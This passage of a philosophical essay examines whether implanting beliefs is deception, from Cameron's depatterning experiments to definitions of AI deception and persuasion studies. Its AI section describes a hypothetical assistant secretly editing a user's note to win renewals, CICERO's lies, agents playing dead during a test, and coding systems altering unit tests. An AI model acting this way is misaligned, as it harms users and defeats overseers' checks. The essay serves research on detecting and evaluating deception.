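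In the destructive stage, which he called "depatterning", he kept patients asleep with drugs for days or weeks and gave them electric shocks far more often than doctors normally did. Patients first lost recent memories, then lost track of where and when they were, and finally stopped being troubled by not knowing. Some could not control their bladders. In the constructive stage, "psychic driving", he played patients recorded messages for many hours a day, sometimes while they were drugged. The early messages usually criticized the patient, and later ones described how he or she should behave.

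From 1957 the CIA paid part of the cost through a front organisation, the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology. In the preface to *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein thanks James Monroe, an officer of the society, for his "consistent support" of their research.

Cameron was much better at erasing memories than at instilling new habits. In a 1967 follow-up by Schwartzman and Termansen, about 60% of the patients questioned still had amnesia for a period before the treatment, ranging from six months to ten years. There is no good evidence that his recordings gave patients the lasting new habits he had hoped for. Even with drugs, electricity and months of unrestricted access to patients, he came nowhere near what philosophers imagine surgeons doing, which is replacing one belief with another without disturbing the rest. The US government settled a lawsuit by former patients in 1988, and the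 Canadian government began compensating others in 1992.

The treatment itself fits none of the three accounts of deception well. Depatterning made people ignorant, which is deception only if one accepts Chisholm and Feehan's negative kind. The recordings communicated something, but much of it was criticism or encouragement that Cameron presumably believed or hoped to make true. He seems to have deceived his patients in a more ordinary way. Many had come to him with anxiety or depression, and he did not tell them that he was experimenting on them. Patients expect a doctor to mention an experiment, so they could reasonably take his silence to mean that the treatment was established.

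## Whether the difference matters morally

Ben would surely rather hear a lie from Andrew than undergo the operation. A lie about vampires is a minor wrong, whereas the operation is a serious assault, even if it gives him the same belief and does him no other injury. Yet on the evidence view and the convincing view, only the lie is deception. If "deception" names an especially bad way of giving someone a false belief, it is odd that the worse of these two acts doesn't count as deception.

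An act such as murder can be terrible without being deception. But Cohen argues that deception is normally worse than manipulation. If that is right, denying that Andrew deceived Ben might seem to reduce Andrew's guilt.

### Cohen's argument from duties

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether lying is worse than misleading someone with a true remark. Cohen thinks there is a more important moral difference between deceiving people and manipulating them into false beliefs without deceiving them.

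Cohen's argument relies on the distinction between negative duties, which require people to refrain from something, and positive duties, which require them to do something. You can keep a duty not to rob your neighbour by staying at home, but helping him may take time and money. Cohen considers positive duties less strict than negative ones, if they are duties at all. The duty not to communicate falsehoods is negative, whereas a duty to make sure that other people reason soundly about what you communicate would be positive. So the shop owner who advertises a cash discount has kept the stricter duty, and if customers wrongly conclude that his shop is cheaper, he has at most failed to protect them from their own mistake.

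Cohen knows that people can abuse this distinction. On one reading of Augustine and Kant, only liars break a negative duty, and John was responsible for whatever he wrongly concluded from Mary's true remark about mononucleosis. Cohen rejects this because the rules about what a remark implies are as much a part of language as the rules about what it states. He therefore needs another reason to hold people responsible for their own conclusions in the shop but not in Mary's case.

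He says that deception is always wrong to some extent, even when something more important outweighs the wrong, but that manipulation is not always wrong, because people could hardly live together without it. They smile to ease a conversation, keep their thoughts to themselves and wait for a good moment to ask a favour. Someone who never did such things would be helpless and intolerably candid. Nor could people avoid manipulation by disclosing everything, since the makers of the blue pill would have to explain the effects of its colour, size, name and packaging, and of the wording of the leaflet.

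Cohen was more cautious in 2023, calling it an open question whether manipulation is always wrong to some extent. He also suggested that if misleading by implication is worse than lying, this may be because it "adds the wrongness of manipulation to that of deception". That explanation requires at least some manipulation to be wrong in its own right.

### Objections to the ranking

Fallis objects that non-deceptive manipulation is very common online, so Cohen's ranking would make much of what happens there a "moral improvement over old-fashioned deception". Suppose a shop replaces its fake reviews of a kettle with flattering photographs that give customers an equally inflated opinion of it. On Cohen's ranking, the shop now treats its customers better, a kind of conclusion Fallis finds counterintuitive. His own definition also separates deception from other manipulation, but he denies that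 this makes deception worse.

Cohen could accept the conclusion about the kettle and still deny that the internet as a whole is an improvement. His ranking compares single acts, and a photograph that misleads a million people may do more harm than a lie that fools a hundred.

His claim that avoiding manipulation is a positive duty is harder to defend. The seller who scented his house with pine did something, and he could have refrained without giving anything up. The pill company did have to choose some colour, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that weakens this excuse. A man on a crowded subway train is bound to bump into other passengers. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for his interview. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him. Similarly, the company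 had to choose a colour, but it didn't have to choose one because of the false belief it would cause.

Cohen's everyday examples don't help the company much. Someone who smiles at a clerk usually isn't trying to give him a false belief. Cohen does say that people routinely create false impressions to protect their privacy, which may well be innocent, but a company that wants to sell more pills isn't protecting its privacy.

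A fair comparison should also keep the stakes the same. Suppose one doctor lies about the risks of an operation, while another gives the patient so much accurate detail that he loses track of the risks. Both patients agree to the operation because they wrongly think it is safe. The second patient seems to have as much reason to complain as the first, and medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent. Cohen can reply that doctors have special obligations, since he allows that context can make a positive duty as strict as a negative one. But then we can't use the ranking to judge which doctor acted worse until we know what doctors owe their patients.

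### Whether the argument covers operations

Cohen's paper could seem to excuse Andrew. It describes altering someone's brain as a way to cause false beliefs without deception, and it treats non-deceptive manipulation as less wrong than deception. Someone might conclude from these claims that Andrew would have acted worse if he had lied.

The argument doesn't support this. The positive duty Cohen describes is to protect people's judgement when they respond to a message, and Andrew sent Ben no message. A duty not to operate on people without their consent is also plainly negative, since Andrew could have fulfilled it by doing nothing. And people can get along without operating on each other's brains. Cohen says in his 2025 book that he is concerned with influence on other people's psychology, and that manipulation in the sense of handling interests him only where it helps to explain such influence.

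His answer to the charge that manipulation is disrespectful has similar limits. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, holds that manipulating people is essentially treating them as if they were machines, but denies that this must involve the disrespect of treating them as objects. He argues, among other reasons, that play can involve manipulation without disrespect and that politeness often requires manipulation. In both cases the people being manipulated can respond, whereas an unconscious patient can't respond to his surgeon.

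Cohen's view that lying is normally worse than flattery is consistent with the view that operating on Ben is worse than either.

### What makes each act wrong

A common view is that deception is wrong because it breaches trust. On this view, when people communicate, they normally give others a right to rely on the truth of what they convey, and deceivers betray that reliance. According to Cohen, Clea Rees uses this idea to argue that misleading by implication is worse than lying, because lying betrays only people's trust in what others state, while misleading by implication also betrays their trust in what others imply.

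The explanation fits lies well. It fits the cash discount less well, because the customers relied on the shop owner to state his prices correctly and he did. It doesn't fit the operation at all if Ben had never met Andrew. If Andrew was Ben's doctor, he betrayed Ben's trust, but secretly removing Ben's kidney would have betrayed it in the same way.

Another explanation is that deceivers use their victims' reasoning against them, as Renzo thinks manipulators do, whereas Andrew didn't use Ben's reasoning at all. A liar depends on the victim to draw sensible conclusions from what people say, and the shop owner depends on his customers to compare prices, though not very carefully.

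Damaging someone's capacity to reason is a different kind of wrong. A plain lie leaves the victim's ability to reason intact, and the cash discount exploits a weakness that the customers already had. Whether an operation does damage depends on how Andrew performs it. If he makes Ben unable to give up the belief in vampires whatever the evidence, Ben can no longer reason properly about vampires. If Ben can revise the new belief as easily as his others, the damage may be slight.

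Causing a false belief may also be wrong in itself, since most people don't want to have false beliefs. Fehige and Wessels conclude that it is often directly wrong if people have some duty to promote or avoid harming each other's welfare, and if welfare consists at least partly in getting what one wants.

| What might make the act wrong | Lie | Cash discount | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It breaches trust in what people communicate | Yes | Doubtful | No |
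| It uses the victim's reasoning against him | Yes | Yes | No |
| It damages his capacity to reason | No | No | Depends on the operation |
| It leaves him with a false belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By this count the operation looks like the mildest of the three, so the table must leave something out. A case in which the implanted belief is true shows what is missing. Suppose Ben thinks the capital of Estonia is Riga. If Andrew tells him it is Tallinn, he does Ben a small favour. If Andrew instead operates on Ben while he is asleep to make him believe this, he commits nearly the same wrong as when he implanted the belief in vampires, even though Ben now has one fewer false belief.

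Most of what is wrong with the operation therefore doesn't depend on the falsehood. Part of the wrong is ordinary assault, but if Andrew used a painless pulse from across the room, Ben could still object that nobody had asked him. Philosophers have recently begun to discuss a right to mental integrity, which might explain his objection. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives a broader explanation that would also apply. Sunstein argues on Kantian grounds that lies, manipulation and paternalistic coercion are wrong for similar reasons, because they deprive people of agency, insult their dignity and fail to respect their autonomy. Changing Ben's mind while he sleeps does all of this, whether or not the new belief is true.

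The operation is worse than a lie because it involves a wrong that most lies don't, so we can condemn it without calling it deception.

### Whether the victim's belief is justified

Suppose the false belief is an ordinary one, that the library closes at five when it really closes at eight. If a librarian lies to Ben about this, he is justified in believing her, because librarians usually know when their libraries close. He isn't justified if he believes a stranger who is obviously joking. So whether victims of deception are justified in their beliefs depends on how good their evidence seemed.

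If Andrew implants only the belief, Ben has no evidence for it. Ben may still be blameless, which is different from being justified. A person is blameless if he hasn't been careless or dishonest in forming his belief, and Ben was unconscious when Andrew implanted his. If Andrew implants an apparent memory of a sign on the library door, Ben may also be justified, according to theories that allow apparent memories to justify beliefs.

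Whether a victim's belief is justified is a poor guide to how badly someone has treated him. The customers who misjudge the cash discount had the right prices in front of them and could have done the sum, so they are partly to blame for their mistake. In some ways this puts them in a worse position than Ben, but it doesn't make the shop owner's trick worse than surgery.

### Whether the victim can find out

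Someone who learns that he has been lied to can usually go back over what the liar told him, but someone whose beliefs were changed by an operation may not know which ones to recheck. Suppose Andrew has planted 20 false beliefs among 10,000 that Ben holds about everyday matters, and then confesses without saying which they are. Only one belief in 500 was planted, so Ben has good reason to keep any particular belief unless something else counts against it. But if he follows this policy, he will keep all 20 false ones. If Andrew had told him 20 lies instead, Ben could have concentrated on what he remembered Andrew telling him.

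Evidence may also fail to change a belief that someone has produced by acting on the brain. Roskies (2015), in *Agency and intervention*, discusses deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode sends electrical pulses into the surrounding tissue. One man received it for the tics of Tourette's syndrome. When his doctors increased the strength of the pulses, he crouched in a corner, spoke in a childish voice and kicked at anyone who came near, because he feared that they would throw him in the basement. Roskies suggests that the current gave him irrational beliefs, neither based on evidence nor sensitive to it.

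He recovered when the doctors reduced the current. He could report that bad childhood memories had overwhelmed him, but he couldn't recall exactly what had happened. Someone who believes a lie can often correct the mistake by checking the facts, whereas this man depended on his doctors to adjust the current. But his case isn't much like Ben's, because nobody meant to give him those beliefs and much else about him changed too. Roskies knew of few reports of anything like inserted beliefs, perhaps because the electrodes sit deep in the brain, while scientists think beliefs are stored in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

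### Whether the victim is responsible for acting on the belief

Suppose Andrew lies to convince Ben that a can of weedkiller contains water, and Ben kills his neighbour's roses with it. Ben is not to blame unless he should have known better, for instance because the can had a warning on it. He still acted as a responsible person, who wanted to water the roses and made a reasonable mistake. Cohen reports Todd Long's view that giving people false information preserves their moral responsibility but gaining control of their psychological mechanisms does not. We should understand this to mean that someone who believes a lie can still be responsible for what he does, even if his ignorance excuses him.

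The literature on free will mostly concerns more drastic changes. In a pair of cases from Mele, Chuck has gradually made himself into a man who is happy to kill, while Sally is a kind person until manipulators replace her values overnight with values like his. Each then kills someone. Most people think Chuck is responsible and Sally is not, although they now have similar values. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes *bypassing* views as explaining this partly by the fact that Sally got her new attitudes in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life. *Manipulator-focused* views instead emphasise that another agent did this to her. The two kinds of view could disagree about Sally if a brain tumour had changed her in the same way.

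Sally's excuse doesn't directly apply to Ben, because Andrew changed one of Ben's beliefs but not his values. Ben still wants to help his neighbour's roses. He has the same excuse, that he thought the can held water, whether Andrew implanted that belief, Andrew lied to him or the can's label was missing. But if Ben sees a warning on the can and ignores it, he may be to blame even if Andrew implanted the belief.

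Roskies gives a reason to judge both cases in this way. She argues that an intervention in someone's brain doesn't remove responsibility merely by being an intervention. In her example, damage to Harry's brain prevents his decisions from leading to action. A neuroscientist detects each decision and sends a pulse past the damaged spot, so that Harry can act on it. This doesn't make Harry less responsible. Roskies concludes that we should look at how an intervention affects a person's capacities, as we do when judging how far a disease reduces responsibility.

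By that test, Ben remains responsible as long as he can still reconsider the belief Andrew implanted. If the operation has left him unable to revise it even after reading the warning, he is more like the man who kicked at his doctors. Ben's responsibility therefore depends more on the extent of the damage than on whether Andrew deceived him.

### Consent

Consent can make altering someone's mind a service rather than an assault. If Ben asks Andrew to remove his memory of a car crash, and understands what he will lose, Andrew may do nothing wrong by removing it.

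Consent can also excuse a lie, but it makes the lie less likely to be believed. Ben might ask a friend to tell him that his singing is good whatever she thinks of it. She doesn't betray his trust when she praises him, but he has little reason to believe her. An operation avoids this problem if it also removes his memory of asking for it, as the Lacuna clinic's does. Ben could ask for a particular false belief and wake up sincerely holding it. On the traditional definition, he would have arranged for someone to deceive him, but if he chose freely and nobody else suffered, it is hard to say who was wronged.

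People sometimes consent to treatment that will impair their own judgement. Roskies describes a 62-year-old Dutch patient for whom brain stimulation relieved severe movement problems but also caused mania, which led him into serious debt. Adjusting the stimulator restored his judgement but left him bedridden. He had to choose, and while mentally competent he decided to live in a psychiatric ward, able to move, rather than in a nursing home with a clear mind. Roskies thinks that respecting patients' autonomy requires giving weight to their own view of which abilities matter most.

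Consent counts only if it is to the intervention itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. This may be justified, but helping her without manipulation would have been better. If Irving instead had her operated on to make her believe that her partner had emigrated, he would also be serving her decision. But she had decided only to leave her partner, and had not agreed to let anyone change her beliefs.

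It is less clear when manipulation makes consent invalid. In Cohen's example of the shoes, your consent to the rich man's million-dollar offer is valid even though he is manipulating you, but your consent to the gang member's threat is not. If the rich man offered Ben the same sum to let a surgeon implant a belief in vampires, Cohen's verdict about the shoes would suggest that Ben's consent was valid too. Those who hold that manipulation undermines consent would disagree. But if the surgeon also removed Ben's memory of the bargain, Ben wouldn't know there was anything to regret, whereas someone who sold his shoes could regret it and try to buy them back.

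## How the line affects the assessment of AI systems

Suppose an AI assistant looks after Ben's notes. Ben has written down that his free trial of the assistant ends on 3 March and that he means to cancel before then. The assistant changes "3 March" to "30 March" without telling him. Ben reads the note, puts off cancelling, and ends up paying for a year. The assistant learned to do this because its training rewarded it whenever users renewed; nobody told it to.

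The edit resembles Andrew's forgery in Otto's notebook, and it seems natural to say that the assistant has deceived Ben. Anyone who tests AI systems for deception therefore has a reason to look for edits like this as well as lies. Published definitions of AI deception mostly agree about the note, though for different reasons, but they disagree about the case where the assistant changes Ben's brain instead.

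### Deception in a structural causal game

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) give a mathematical version of Carson's definition of deception in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*. They define belief and intention in terms of behaviour, to avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds.

A structural causal game is a diagram of who can affect what. Its variables are facts about the environment, the agents' decisions, and the agents' utilities, which are numbers measuring how well things turn out for each agent. Solid arrows show which variables influence which, and dotted arrows show what an agent observes before deciding. Each agent chooses a policy, a rule for deciding based on what it observes, to maximize its expected utility.

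Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target then decides whether to attack. The target gains 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone. The signaller gains 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

In one stable outcome of this game, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, because the target leaves it alone, but would get only 1 by retreating. The target has no reason to attack a defender, since nine in ten defenders are strong.

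According to Ward and colleagues, a signaller deceives a target about some claim if the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the claim although it is false, and the signaller does not believe it. The weak signaller meets these conditions:

- An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knows the claim is true and would have acted differently had it known the claim was false. The target leaves the weak signaller alone, as it would a strong one, and would have attacked if it had known the truth.
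- An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have done something else had the effect already been secured. If the target was never going to attack, a weak signaller would have retreated and gained 3.
- The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong, because it defends whether it is strong or weak.

Every signaller defends, so the target learns nothing from seeing the defence. It was 90% confident that the signaller was strong beforehand, and it still is afterwards. The weak signaller has therefore stopped the target from correcting a false belief rather than created one, which Carson's clause about persisting in a belief also covers.

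Two more examples match Austin's distinction between accidents and mistakes. A submarine honestly reports where a minefield is, but noise garbles the message and another submarine gets the location wrong. A tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate calls a ball in when it was out. Neither deceives anyone, because the submarine does not intend to cause a false belief and the umpire believes the ball was in.

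The rewritten note counts as deception on this definition. Ben acts as though he knows that the trial ends on 30 March, and he would have cancelled if he had known the date was wrong. The assistant doesn't act as though 30 March were the real date, because then it would have had no reason to edit the note. An experiment could apply the test for intention. If the assistant leaves the notes alone when users have already decided to renew, that is evidence that it edits the other notes to get renewals.

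### False beliefs that serve some other outcome

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception more loosely in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than truth. An AI system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals. Its behavior only has to follow a regular pattern that tends to give people false beliefs, and that pattern has to result from the system optimizing for something other than truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user.

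Some of their examples are lies. Meta built a system called CICERO to play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players make and break alliances. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England protection if anyone invaded there. After a technical fault took CICERO offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

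Other examples involve no statement. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game *StarCraft II*, distracted its opponents by sending troops to places it did not intend to attack. The troops are like the burglar's footprints, since they mislead an opponent only if he takes them as a sign of what is coming. That makes them deception on the evidence view, but Cohen would have trouble counting them as deception. In another case, software agents learned to play dead, much like the hog-nosed snake, during a test meant to eliminate the ones that reproduced fastest. Unlike the snake's predator, though, the test presumably could not have beliefs.

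The definition requires a regular pattern, so one altered note would not count as deception. The assistant is deceiving its users if it often moves dates in the direction that produces renewals, but if it does so once in a million notes, it may have made an error.

Park and colleagues also propose the more intuitive test of whether people would call the behaviour deceptive if a human did it. This fits the note and CICERO's lies, but fits some of their other examples badly. Language models often repeat popular misconceptions from their training text, such as that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis. Park and colleagues count this as deception because the model is imitating text rather than pursuing the truth. But a person who repeated the claim after hearing it all his life would be mistaken rather than deceptive.

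### Signals that benefit the sender

*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of deception on the study of animal signals. A signaller sends a signal to a receiver, who forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if the receiver's action benefits or could benefit the signaller, the action is rational given the receiver's belief, and that belief differs from the signaller's own. Signals include actions as well as words.

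The altered note is a signal in this sense. Ben reads it and forms a belief about the date, and waiting would be rational if the trial did end on 30 March. His waiting also earns the assistant its reward. Carson's and Mahon's definitions don't require the deceiver to benefit. If the assistant had changed the date of a friend's birthday and gained nothing from it, Ben would be just as mistaken, but Chen and colleagues would not call it deception.

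Chen and colleagues' condition on belief has a stranger consequence, because they add that the receiver's belief need not be false. Pablo Ibbieta, the prisoner in Sartre's story, sent the guards a signal, and they acted rationally on it. Their belief differed from his, and he benefited because they spared him for the time being. By these conditions he deceived them, although what he got them to believe was true. Chen and colleagues may not have wanted this result, since elsewhere they describe deception as inducing false beliefs.

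The definition helps separate deception from hallucination, in which an AI system fabricates information because it lacks the right answer. Chen and colleagues look for signs of strategy, and count a false signal as deceptive if it becomes more likely when the system stands to gain from it, recurs in similar situations, and changes what people believe and do in a way that benefits the system.

Suppose an audit of the assistant finds 40 wrong dates in notes about free trials. If the assistant were just careless, we would expect about half of the dates to be too late and half too early. If 38 are too late, carelessness is a poor explanation, because an even split would produce 38 or more late dates less than once in a billion audits. The auditors could then correct the dates for a random half of the affected users and see whether more of them cancel, without having to settle whether the assistant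 intends anything.

### Deception as a kind of manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four things manipulation might depend on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on one definition. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulators don't have to cause false beliefs. For example, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane might tell you about recent crashes that really happened.

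An AI system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. One way to find such incentives is to draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's decision to its reward that runs through the person. For the assistant, the path goes from the edited note to Ben's belief, to his renewal, and then to the reward.

A system can have an incentive without acting on it. During training, an assistant might alter a note at random while trying out different actions. Carroll and colleagues think it would be too broad to call this manipulation, even if the edit was covert, harmful and rewarded. For a system to have intent, they say, we should be able to understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that its designers remain responsible for making it safe.

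Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change him. Harm is harder to assess, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Harm is fairly easy to assess in Ben's case, since he would have kept his money. It is much harder to assess when a news feed gradually changes someone's politics, since his politics might have changed anyway and people disagree about which changes are bad.

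The altered note involves all four, so it is a clear case of manipulation. It is also deception, because it causes a belief that the assistant treats as false. But if every deception is manipulation, then Smith manipulated the passer-by when he said "No clue!" to get rid of him, and Cohen denies that he did. An evaluator who counts every deception as manipulation should expect the category to include many crude lies that involve no insight into the victim.

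### When the assistant changes the brain

Now suppose the assistant controls an implant in Ben's brain. It leaves his note alone and adjusts the implant to make him believe the trial ends on 30 March. Nobody can yet install a chosen belief in this way, but the case shows what each definition depends on.

| Definition | The assistant rewrites the note | The assistant changes Ben's brain |
|---|---|---|
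| Ward and colleagues | Deception | Deception, if Ben would still respond to the truth |
| Park and colleagues | Deception, if it is part of a pattern | Deception, if it is part of a pattern |
| Chen and colleagues | Deception | Unclear, because there may be no signal |
| Carroll and colleagues | Deception and manipulation | Manipulation, if it is covert, and perhaps deception |

Ward and colleagues put no condition on how the false belief comes about, so they would normally count the brain change as deception. They may not have noticed an exception. On their definition, Ben believes the later date only if he would have acted differently had he known it was wrong, and in the game, knowing something means observing it. Suppose the assistant alters Ben so thoroughly that he would ignore even a letter confirming the real date. He then fails the test for belief, so the assistant hasn't deceived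 him about the date, which is odd because this change is the more drastic one.

Park and colleagues don't restrict the means either, though they explain their definition by discussing what AI systems communicate. Their more intuitive test is whether people would call the change deceptive if a human did it. That doesn't help here, because we would first have to decide whether Andrew deceived Ben, and philosophers disagree about that.

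Chen and colleagues require a signal, which seems to exclude the implant, although engineers would call an electrical pulse a signal. The other conditions don't exclude it. They require Ben's action to be rational given his belief, and waiting is rational if he believes the trial ends on 30 March, however he came to believe it. The definition is therefore close to the evidence view if "signal" means something the receiver interprets, and close to the traditional definition if it means any output that affects the receiver.

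This ambiguity already matters in software. Programmers write unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a larger program works. Some AI coding systems have learned to alter the tests so that faulty code passes, and Chen and colleagues count this as deception. A programmer who sees that every test has passed has misleading evidence. But Chen and colleagues also allow the receiver to be an evaluation procedure, and altering a test changes what it checks without misleading it, which is more like operating on someone than lying to him.

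Carroll and colleagues would count secretly changing Ben's brain as manipulation, because the assistant has an incentive to make the change, plans it, hides it and harms him. It is less certain that they would also call it deception. They describe deception as a "sender" causing a "receiver" to have a belief that the sender thinks is false, and those two terms may or may not imply a message.

Their treatment of covertness raises a further difficulty. They suggest that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is persuaded, while someone who knows but doesn't agree is coerced. This would imply that the assistant persuades Ben if he asks it to implant the belief that Tallinn is the capital of Estonia. But surgically implanting a belief isn't persuasion, even with the patient's permission. The suggestion works for conversations, where people who agree to an influence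 can usually still reject what they hear.

The choice between these definitions matters more for testing an assistant than for designing one. If the assistant earned nothing from renewals, it would have no incentive to change Ben's note or his brain, whichever definition we use. But a tester who looks only for misleading signals might never inspect the implant.

### What a check for false statements misses

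The simplest way to test an AI system for deception is to compare its statements with the facts. This would catch CICERO's remark about its girlfriend, but it could miss the altered note. Suppose Ben asks when his trial ends and the assistant replies, "Your note has 30 March." The reply is true, so a checker who read the whole conversation would find nothing wrong with it. To find the deception, the checker would have to compare the note with what Ben originally wrote.

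The test also flags too many cases. It would flag a hallucinated reference, which is false but may gain the system nothing, and lies that nobody believed.

The definition a tester chooses therefore affects what she has to record. On Cohen's view, she needs the system's statements and what a competent listener would take them to imply. On the evidence view, she also needs everything else the system changed that the user might rely on, such as files, search results, test results and the order of a list. On the traditional definition, she has to find out what users believe and trace their false beliefs back to the system, by any route. The earlier study that measured belief misalignment in conversations did part of this. But measuring beliefs would not show whether a false belief came from a lie, an altered note or an implant.

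### Experiments on persuasion

Recent experiments show how much an AI system can influence people in conversation, but most of them did not measure deception.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison with skilled humans, made up of four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral subject.

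In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people about 14 points further than the control conversation. Ordinary people acting as persuaders managed 4.7 points, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition managed 8.3. Many of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then managed 9.7, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. In the third experiment, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm managed 6.9.

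The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it provided. It wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

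The researchers used an automated system to check these claims. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracy, as their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

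These studies measured attitudes to policies and donations to charity, not false beliefs, and a person can support a policy or give to a charity without being wrong about anything. Some participants presumably came to believe inaccurate claims, but the researchers counted the claims, not the resulting beliefs. They found that AI systems are very persuasive and that audiences can't easily tell when the systems are wrong. This suggests that such systems could deceive people effectively, but it doesn't show how often they did.

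The findings also bear on the doctor who describes an operation in so much detail that the patient loses track. A typical 14-minute conversation contained 37 claims, or about one every 23 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to evaluate the arguments critically. If an AI system made only accurate claims, but made them so fast that people reached a false conclusion, a check for false statements would find nothing. Cohen would call this manipulation and not deception, so an evaluator who accepted his view would need a separate test for it.

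When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied.

### Experiments that measured belief

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring deception. In the study, 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The models could substantially increase people's belief in the theories as well as reduce it. People who heard the case for a conspiracy also rated the model as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against.

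If the theory was false and the model convinced someone of it by lying, this looks like deception on all three philosophical views, assuming a language model can intend things. If it can't, the researchers who instructed it might be the deceivers, acting through the model. That would resemble Andrew hiring a ghostwriter for the vampire book, except that the researchers followed up with corrections, which reversed the effect.

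Telling the model to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. This suggests that most of the effect depended on false or misleading claims, which a fact-checker could in principle catch. Any remaining effect would come from selecting and arranging true information, as when the investment firm sent Ben accurate records of only its three best funds.

*Just the Facts* (2026) gives some further evidence about how models change beliefs. It tested several versions of a conversation intended to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. When the model was not told to persuade but could still offer relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the ordinary persuasive version. Belief fell much less when the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument.

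In these conversations, the model influenced people mainly by giving them what they took to be reasons. On the evidence view, influence can be deception only if it works this way. A tester who found that an AI system could change beliefs just as much without offering evidence would have reason to worry about non-deceptive manipulation instead.

### Covert and open persuasion

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about and may fail to resist it. This suggests that hidden persuasion might be more powerful than open persuasion, which Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

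Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points.

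The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the subject arose naturally, so its users may have heard much less argument. That limitation is realistic, since users would soon notice a chatbot that kept bringing up tax policy in unrelated conversations. *Just the Facts* suggests that secrecy adds little when the amount of argument is similar. Warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and belief in conspiracy theories still fell by 9.1 points.

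Velez and colleagues also measured attitudes to a policy, not false beliefs. Their covert chatbot could still have deceived users about its purpose. They may have assumed that it was giving them ordinary answers, which would be a false belief like Isaac's about why Nicole came to see him. On the traditional definition, whether this was deception depends on whether someone intended that belief or only meant to avoid drawing attention to the chatbot's purpose. In either case, the mistake did not lead people to change their minds much about the policy.

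Where the line is drawn affects how AI systems are classified by risk. If influence is manipulative because it is covert, the covert chatbot manipulated its users and the open one only persuaded them, although the open one had far more effect. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, draws the line differently in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Simon writes that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation "forgoes that process by deceiving people". By that standard, even the covert chatbot may have persuaded its users, since they could inspect its arguments. But the standard also makes deception part of manipulation, so it would leave out the mother's open guilt trip. A chatbot that begs a lonely user not to log off could use guilt in the same way, without deceiving anybody.

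### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act prohibits harmful uses of both deception and manipulation, so it does not have to choose between them. Article 5 bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the technique has the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. The ban also depends on harm, and Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to significant harms, especially to people's physical or psychological health or their financial interests.

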